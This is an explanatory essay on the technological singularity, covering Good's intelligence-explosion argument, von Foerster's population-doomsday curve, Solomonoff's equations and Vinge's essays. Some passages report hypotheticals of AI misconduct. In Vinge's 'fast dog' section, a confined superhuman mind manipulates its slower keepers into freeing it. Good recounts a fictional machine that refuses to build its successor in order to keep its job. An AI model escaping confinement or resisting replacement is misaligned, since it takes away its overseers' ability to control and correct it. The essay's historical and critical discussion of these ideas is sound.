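# The technological singularity: its origins, what its proponents predict about superintelligence and human merger with it, and the case against a godlike machine

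## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than unaided humans can follow or foresee. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better one, which would design a better one still. After enough rounds, proponents say, people with ordinary brains could not tell what would happen next. Many add that people could move beyond ordinary human intelligence by joining their minds to the machines.

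The word "singularity" covers several claims, and writers who use it often mean only one or two of them. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature. Even Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularized the term, used more than one of them in the same essay.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity where it has no finite value. One example is 1/(T − t), where t is the present date in years and T is a fixed future date. The quantity is 0.1 ten years before T, 1 one year before, 10 about five weeks before, and roughly 100 four days before. At T, the formula divides one by zero, which has no answer. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. It is the standard example of singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation continued to hold.

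This differs from exponential growth, though people often confuse the two. An exponential quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. It can grow very steeply, but it is finite at every date. The table compares 1/(T − t) with the exponential that matches it ten years and one year before T.

| Time | 1/(T − t) | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years before T | 0.1 | 0.1 |
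| 5 years before | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 1 year before | 1 | 1 |
| 5 weeks before | 10 | 1.26 |
| 4 days before | about 100 | 1.29 |
| At T | no value | 1.29 |

The exponential doubles every 2.7 years forever. The hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

Whether growth is exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Sandberg discusses a general law for knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ sets how much the existing stock speeds up the production of more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the stock starts at 1 and grows at first by 7 per cent a year. With φ = 2, it reaches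 infinity after about 14 years. With φ = 1.1, it takes about 143 years, by which time exponential growth would have raised the stock to about 22,000.

Hardly anyone thinks growth will literally become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of the singularity but remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that the word has led people to assume a literal infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Growth economists tend to choose equations that rule out infinity from the start. Sandberg argues that an equation with a singularity may describe the present and near future quite well, then stop applying as it nears T, the time when it would reach infinity, because something the model leaves out takes over. That seems right, but it helps the proponents less than it first appears to, because the equation can't be used to predict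 what happens after it fails. One possibility is an S-curve, on which growth starts out exponentially and then levels off as useful discoveries run out.

In his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he took the word from mathematics in a broader sense, meaning a place where "some regularity property is lost" and where nothing need become infinite. For example, the absolute value of x is zero at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there, and the slope on one side is no guide to the slope on the other. He also drew an analogy to physics, where a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. In the 1993 essay, he had called the technological singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded".

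The term also has an older use in physics. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a ridge between two valleys, where an imperceptible nudge determines which way an object falls and prediction becomes impossible. Maxwell's example involves a small cause with a large effect, but no accelerating progress or superior mind.

### Three readings

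Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) offers the most useful classification of the term's meanings. He wrote it for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He gives each of three schools a modest core claim and a strong one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil takes the singularity to mean accelerating change. In his view, technology helps people develop more technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who expect the next few decades to bring only as much change as the last few will therefore underestimate it. The strong version of this claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology, including human-level AI, will arrive.

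Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. On this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and the future will be different in kind once something smarter produces it. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since you would have to play at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. This looks too strong to believe as it stands, because a weak player who has no idea what Deep Blue's next move will be can still be confident that it will win.

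Good and Yudkowsky himself understand the singularity as an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this claim, Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process keeps growing only if that average stays above one. At an average of 0.9, a single improvement leads to nine more in total before the process dies out, while at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred.

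Yudkowsky complains that people mix these ideas together. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the world in 2099 contradicts Vinge's school, which says nobody can predict that far. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after the researchers think much faster, which the explosion school denies.

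A person can hold any one of the three without the others. For example, if human researchers, in growing numbers and with better instruments, kept progress accelerating for another two centuries but never built a mind smarter than their own, there would be accelerating change without the other two.

Sandberg has a simple model, which he calls linear takeover, of how prediction could reach a limit without acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. No machine improves itself, but machine intelligence still passes the human level, and after that people share the world with minds they can't predict. The crossing might feel abrupt, because people are less sensitive to differences between intelligences far below their own than to differences near it.

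An intelligence explosion could follow decades of stagnation if one laboratory found a method that everyone else had missed. It need not be unpredictable either. If the builders knew what goals they had given the machine, they could foresee a fair amount of what it would do, even if they could not foresee how.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of the word. He distinguishes it from a loose sense, in which ever more rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In his example of the strict sense, each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first design takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add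 up to four years, so infinitely many generations would have to fit within that period.

Without the doubling of speed, growth in the same example is much slower. If every generation takes two calendar years, a gain of 10 per cent each time is ordinary exponential growth, and intelligence takes more than 14 years to double. Most of the rapid growth therefore comes from the shrinking time per generation. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite growth, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave a great deal of room for improvement. He also assumes, for simplicity, that there is a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" means something.

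Researchers now tend to prefer the narrower term "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to bring the subject to a wide audience, sets the older term aside in his first chapter, saying that the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the heading of the singularity. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the narrower term in the title of their 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

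### Superintelligence, self-improvement and merging

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is the same idea. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave the definition that most later writers follow, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation. He leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. Chalmers's definition is stricter and requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

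In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build a still better one. A single program rewriting its own code is one form of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a feedback process that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

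Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines the term more strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "We are not there yet". Whether the process has begun therefore depends on the definition. A laboratory whose models write much of the code for their successors falls short of Anthropic's standard, but it could already meet the broader one if the help compounds from one system to the next. A rising share of work done by AI does not by itself show that the help compounds.

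Merging means joining a human mind to machine intelligence. The proposed routes are implants, gradual replacement of the brain with artificial parts, and uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer that then runs it. Implants would rely on a brain–computer interface, a device that lets a computer read signals from the brain or write signals into it. Merging is the extreme form of intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with tools, networks or interfaces. For example, a chemist who uses a good search engine amplifies her intelligence without merging with a machine.

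The word "singularity" covers both the creation of a machine that surpasses humans and the merging of humans with machines. Only merger would change humans themselves, and it raises the question of whether a person who merged with a machine would still be the same person. Good's version requires only a machine. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Kurzweil's singularity as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Each could also advance the other. Yudkowsky illustrates the feedback loop with people who use brain–computer interfaces to improve their minds, then use their improved minds to design better interfaces. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A program that proves new theorems, for example, gives no reason to think surgeons could connect a mathematician's brain to it.

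Vinge saw an advantage in amplifying human minds, since researchers with amplified minds might keep up with events as a runaway approached. His friend Mike Gannis objected that human brains have been shaped by millions of years of violent evolution, and that machines designed from nothing might be less destructive. Gannis indicated that if people did go ahead with "turning ourselves into gods", he would trust only himself to be first.

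### Two premises that arrive without argument

Gannis was joking, but the word "gods" appears throughout this literature, often with nothing to support it. Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." The premise is that a superintelligence could do more or less anything, but none of the definitions above includes that. Bostrom compares an intellect with the best human brains, and Chalmers's mouse comparison describes a large gap, not an absence of limits. An intellect could surpass all humans at every mental task and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. The definitions leave open whether its powers would be nearly unlimited, and there are serious objections to that idea.

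The other premise is that humans who joined a superintelligence would have access to all information. This assumes that the godlike machine exists, that it has all information, that the connection could transmit it, and that a recognisably human mind could take it in. A case for merging doesn't establish any of this. Superior intelligence also wouldn't recover facts that have left no trace, such as the contents of a letter that somebody burned unread in 1820.

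## From von Neumann's remark to Solomonoff's equation, 1958–1985

### A sentence in an obituary

Writers on the singularity usually trace the term to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957, but the wording comes from his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In his tribute, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and human ways of life were changing faster and faster. He wrote that the change gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

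That sentence is the only record of the remark. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and he doesn't make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity". The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines or minds greater than human. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's fear that people might lose interest in science and turn to "entirely different things", so they seem to have been discussing how people would live and what they would care about.

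In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann had described his own worry that technology was running out of room to expand. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry could spread into new territory, which gave the industrial revolution a margin of safety. By 1955 that margin had gone. He thought the world had become too small and too badly organised for its technology, a crisis that did not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people.

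"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/(T − t) has a different kind of singularity at T, called a pole, where it gets larger and larger as t approaches T. Near an essential singularity, a function has no such trend and repeatedly comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood. If the two mathematicians meant the phrase literally, it suits an unpredictable future better than one in which some quantity shoots upwards, but they may have chosen it just for its sound.

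### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Ulam gave no date. On 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They calculated that the human population would become infinite on the date in the title if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

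Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. As fruit flies multiply in a milk bottle, each fly gets less food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can talk to one another and cooperate, so that a larger population is a stronger coalition against nature. If so, the growth rate per person should rise as the population rises. They fitted a formula of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

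N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. With an exponent this close to 1, the formula is almost exactly the hyperbola 1/(T − t). In terms of the general law X′ = gX^φ, φ is about 2, because a population twice as large adds people four times as fast.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The famous Friday comes from converting 0.87 of a year into a calendar date, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecast appeared to be becoming more reliable.

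They were at least half joking. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) points out that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and took the date to mark the limit of the equation. The equation also has a limit in the past. When von Foerster and his co-authors traced it back to a population of one, they arrived at a date about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

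The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Fitted formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the real population was ahead of the doomsday curve. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's list of articles includes two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population fell behind the curve around 1993, but the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. Using the formula above and the UN estimates, the lines cross between those two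 dates. In October 2026, a month before the predicted doomsday, Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that the world population was still finite.

The model had begun to fail well before 1993. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2 per cent by the late 1970s and 72 per cent by the middle of 2025. The real growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. It dropped below the required rate in the 1970s, but the population was ahead of the curve by then, and the curve took about twenty years to catch up. Anyone who checked only the population total would have gone on thinking the model was right long after the pattern of growth had changed.

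Families had fewer children, partly because of urbanisation and better access to education, according to Canal 26. Von Foerster and his colleagues had said that the way to avoid doomsday was to halve the birth rate, though they expected this to need some deliberate control, which they called a "peoplo-stat". The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports, and most of the world needed no such control. The UN now expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

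The mechanism may have been right even though the date was wrong, which is roughly what the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960*. On his reading, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, and this loop drove history until population growth slowed in the 1960s. Machinery replaced some of the missing labour, but societies no longer turned new wealth into new researchers at the old rate. He suggests that AI might restart the loop because it could turn money into researchers directly. This hypothesis involves a new mechanism, so two thousand years of population data can't confirm it.

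### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Unlike Ulam's remark and the doomsday equation, I. J. Good's argument, which he worked on for several years, needs a mind greater than a human one. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) said that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

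Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how people might reach that point. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, in case several came into conflict.

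Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the best hope of explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses, but he thought there was probably no ceiling. One of the book's editors objected in a note after the essay that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The objection is serious, though the editor's example, psychical research, now looks dated.

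The version that everyone cites is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes up only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
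4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 establish that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself, which step 3 requires. This is easy to argue for the first machine. If people designed it, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless their design was already close to the best possible.

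Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves implicit the assumption that the process can repeat. For it to repeat, the ability to design must keep growing with intelligence, so that the second machine is a better designer than the first and not just better at chess or chemistry. For an explosion, each gain in intelligence must also be large enough. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third 5 per cent more intelligent than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent more intelligent than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Good's first three steps are all true in this case, but there is no explosion. Philosophers later set out such premises one at a time and argued over each.

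Good discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no argument for the factor of two, although his answer to Bowden depends heavily on it.

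Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we …*, a book excerpt published by Gizmodo, complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition. The condition is also odd, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, which works only if it is already willing to answer honestly. In 1959 Good had taken a more sensible view of the difficulty, wanting people to give the machines the right aim beforehand.

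According to the same excerpt, writers also tend to omit the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good doesn't really argue for this. He says the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve both the social problems it created and those that "microbes and men" had already created. But he also mentions that the human race might become redundant. If that is a real possibility, it is a reason to doubt that people should build the machine early.

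Good was equally ambivalent about the machine's value. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he warned that "the sign is uncertain". A megakeynes is £10¹⁷, more than 100,000 years of the world's economic output at the time. He reckoned that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed.

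Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody had done so by 1978 or by the end of the century. He predicted the machine's design much more accurately. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by reinforcement and was highly skilled with language, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. He also expected the artificial neurons to communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which they do not.

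### Solomonoff's equation

Good's argument contains no quantities, so it provides no way to estimate how long an intelligence explosion would take. Ray Solomonoff tried to work that out. He attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name, and he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction (Grace Solomonoff, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, 2026).

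In the mid-1980s the price of a given amount of computing power halved about every four years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that computer scientists caused this decline, and that twice as many of them would halve the price in two years instead of four. Once a machine could do a computer scientist's work, people could add researchers by buying machines. These machines would make computing cheaper, so the same spending would then add researchers at a faster rate.

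He wrote this as two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that the community grows by whatever the money buys. The second says that the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the number of researchers. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, which makes the price halve every four years when c is 1. Combining the two gives

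dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, its growth depends on c², the same kind of feedback that von Foerster and his colleagues had found in population. So c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. An R of 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to match the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then reach infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of c's growth comes from the feedback.

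In a worked example, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He treated the community as equivalent to ten thousand such machines, which would have cost 100 billion dollars. After 40 years of halving, the price would be 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, so the infinity comes about 11 years later, around 2036. The table follows the exact solution for this case.

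| Size of research community (humans = 1) | Years since the start | Time left before infinity | Time for the price of computing to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 11 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 14 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 4 days | 35 hours |

Solomonoff knew that such infinities usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. "Though infinity is a bit high", he wrote, it seemed very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The table shows that even this lower estimate depends on the equations holding almost to the end. In his model the community reaches 100 only six weeks before the end, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. If the equations fail a year earlier, the gain is about tenfold.

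Readers often meet the argument in a shorter form that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In this version, computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' working time. Once machines do the research, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, as in Chalmers's example of the strict singularity. It leaves out money and makes the researchers faster, whereas Solomonoff's model makes them more numerous.

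Both versions assume that machine scientists can completely replace human ones and that each halving of the price takes no more work than the one before. Solomonoff's equations would still reach infinity, though later, if additional researchers contributed less, for example if doubling the community raised the pace of research by only half. But if problems got harder, so that each halving took twice as much research as the last, the community would grow exponentially and there would be no infinite point.

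The assumptions about capital are even more generous. A steady budget is assumed to buy ever more machines, new designs to become working hardware at once, without new factories or experiments, and old computers never to wear out. If prices halved every two weeks, factories would have to turn out whole new generations of chips in less time than most firms need to order the equipment. Ord has since shown that any fixed minimum time for a round of improvement rules out the infinity.

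The equations also contain no physical limit on how cheap or fast computing can become. Solomonoff identified the continued fall in cost as the critical assumption. So far, he wrote, it had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several others that might sustain it for a few more orders of magnitude. Beyond those, he said, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

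In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that he might have overestimated the size of machine required. Human scientists have to share their ideas through speech and writing, but the parts of a single large machine could exchange everything in full detail, so doubling its size should more than double its output. But he also thought he might have underestimated the cost of hardware equivalent to a brain by a factor of three to ten.

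The equations apply only once a machine can do a computer scientist's job, and Solomonoff was much vaguer about when that would happen. He thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to fifty years, though two to twenty-five was much more likely. Machines that could usefully work on improving themselves, and machines that could read almost any English text, might follow in five or ten years. Language models later learned to read English before researchers had agreed on a general theory.

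He also worried about how a research community a hundred times larger would affect everyone else. The previous century had produced relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of these arriving in a single year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and he wrote that people would be foolish to use any technology the machines couldn't explain this way.

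## Vinge's singularity, 1983–1993

### The novelist's problem

Solomonoff hoped that the machines would explain their inventions to people. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, thought people might not be able to understand the explanations. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni*. He calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

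Vinge's idea grew out of a problem in writing fiction. A novelist can give a character a faster-than-light ship without knowing how to build one, but can't give her a cleverer plan than the novelist can think of. The author can make her quick by spending a month on a decision she makes in a second, or lucky by using knowledge of the ending to let her guess right, but her every thought is still one the author could have had. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge called it nearly impossible to write a fun story about characters "slipping beyond human ken".

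Vinge wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. In his view, a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

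Vinge's fiction tends not to show the singularity directly. According to the SF Encyclopedia, suspended animation carries the characters of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) past the period when the novel implies it took place. The Long Now Foundation describes the central mystery of the series as what happened to everybody else.

A novelist's failure to imagine a greater mind doesn't show that such a mind can exist, or when one might arrive. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, traces today's warnings of human extinction to the *Omni* piece. But Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959, and Vinge's famous passage is about understanding rather than survival.

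### Four routes and an analogy

Vinge set out the full argument ten years later at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways it could happen:

- Somebody builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
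- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each of the four independently had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. But he also said that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. If hardware stopped improving, all three could fail together, so having four routes raises the chance of success by less than it would if they were independent.

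Good's argument started with a machine that designs machines, but Vinge thought any of the four routes would set off the same runaway. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a change by letting creatures live or die with it. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so a person can picture the coming winter and sew a coat, while a species may need thousands of years to evolve a thicker one. Vinge thought people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected machines to run such simulations much faster still and to work on building more intelligent machines, among other things. He expected developments that people had placed a million years away to arrive in the next century.

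In a September 1998 email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out two facts that fit this badly. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter. He expected their total power to overtake that of all human brains within a few decades if trends held.

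Finney's reply addresses only the second fact. People could simulate the world in their heads for tens of thousands of years before progress became fast, which happened only as they added farming, writing, trade and science. So a better simulator may be necessary for a runaway, but the human example doesn't show that it is enough. Vinge still used the analogy in a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quoted, as one reason to think that a successful experiment could transform the world in hours. Vinge (2010) preferred a comparison with the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. That took millions of years, and he thought the coming era could produce as much variety in decades.

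### The fast dog

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge argued that this would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

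Vinge called a human-level mind run faster "weak superhumanity." He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a million times normal speed, three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years of experience. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. He couldn't say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living for a thousand years. He added that rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that thinking about the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

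Weak superhumanity would make the future hard to predict, because so much thinking would happen in so little time. For much the same reason, nobody in 1700 could have foreseen the year 2000. But a person from 1700 could be taught how a telephone works, and people could likewise learn what fast human minds had discovered, even if they never caught up. The future would be unknowable, rather than just hard to predict, only if the minds shaping it were strongly superhuman.

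The dog example is weak evidence for that. It shows that speed can't make up for the wrong kind of mind, but it doesn't show that some other mind would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. People have language and abstract reasoning, which dogs lack, and these may be enough to understand almost anything if it is broken into small enough steps.

Hanson pressed a similar point in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and 13 did. In his replies to them, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that anything with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, perhaps slowly. He restated his claim more modestly, saying that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In *Singularity*, an email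 to the discussion group, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object much to this weaker claim.

Vinge also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the part that makes decisions may be small. A greater mind might have a decision-making part no deeper than a person's, with far more going on unconsciously. It would seem like a human with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". He still leaned towards the stronger claim, but said this more level-headed picture had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

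Finney thought people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds even if, as in the usual comparison, we are like insects beside them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and this rule works because some people do try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time without understanding them. Finney was right that simple rules can work, but they cover only familiar dangers, and avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly when people turn its meadow into a car park.

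### Amplifying people

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier route than pure AI. He argued that human beings already contain solutions to the hardest problems, so building on them should be easier than working out what people are and then reproducing all of it in machines. He also thought amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. In his view, whenever people get better at finding information and passing it on, they have in some sense raised their intelligence above its natural level. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

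He wanted researchers to take this road as seriously as AI, and suggested several projects:

- Computer scientists would give people a part in problems they normally leave to machines, such as searching for the best of many possible designs, with displays that draw on human intuition.
- Artists would work with computers as partners, and not just use them to save labour.
- Chess tournaments would admit teams of a person and a computer.
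- Engineers would let people reach computers and networks without sitting at a desk.
- Programs that advise decision-makers would also take guidance from them.
- Office networks would help a team work as a "combination organism" that is more effective than its members.
- People would treat the whole internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this was advancing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

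Much of this happened. Billions of people now carry phones connected to the internet, and human–computer teams began competing at chess in 1998. For some years a good team could beat a program playing alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner had less and less to add. This suggests a limit to the whole approach, since a partnership may be superhuman only while the person still contributes something.

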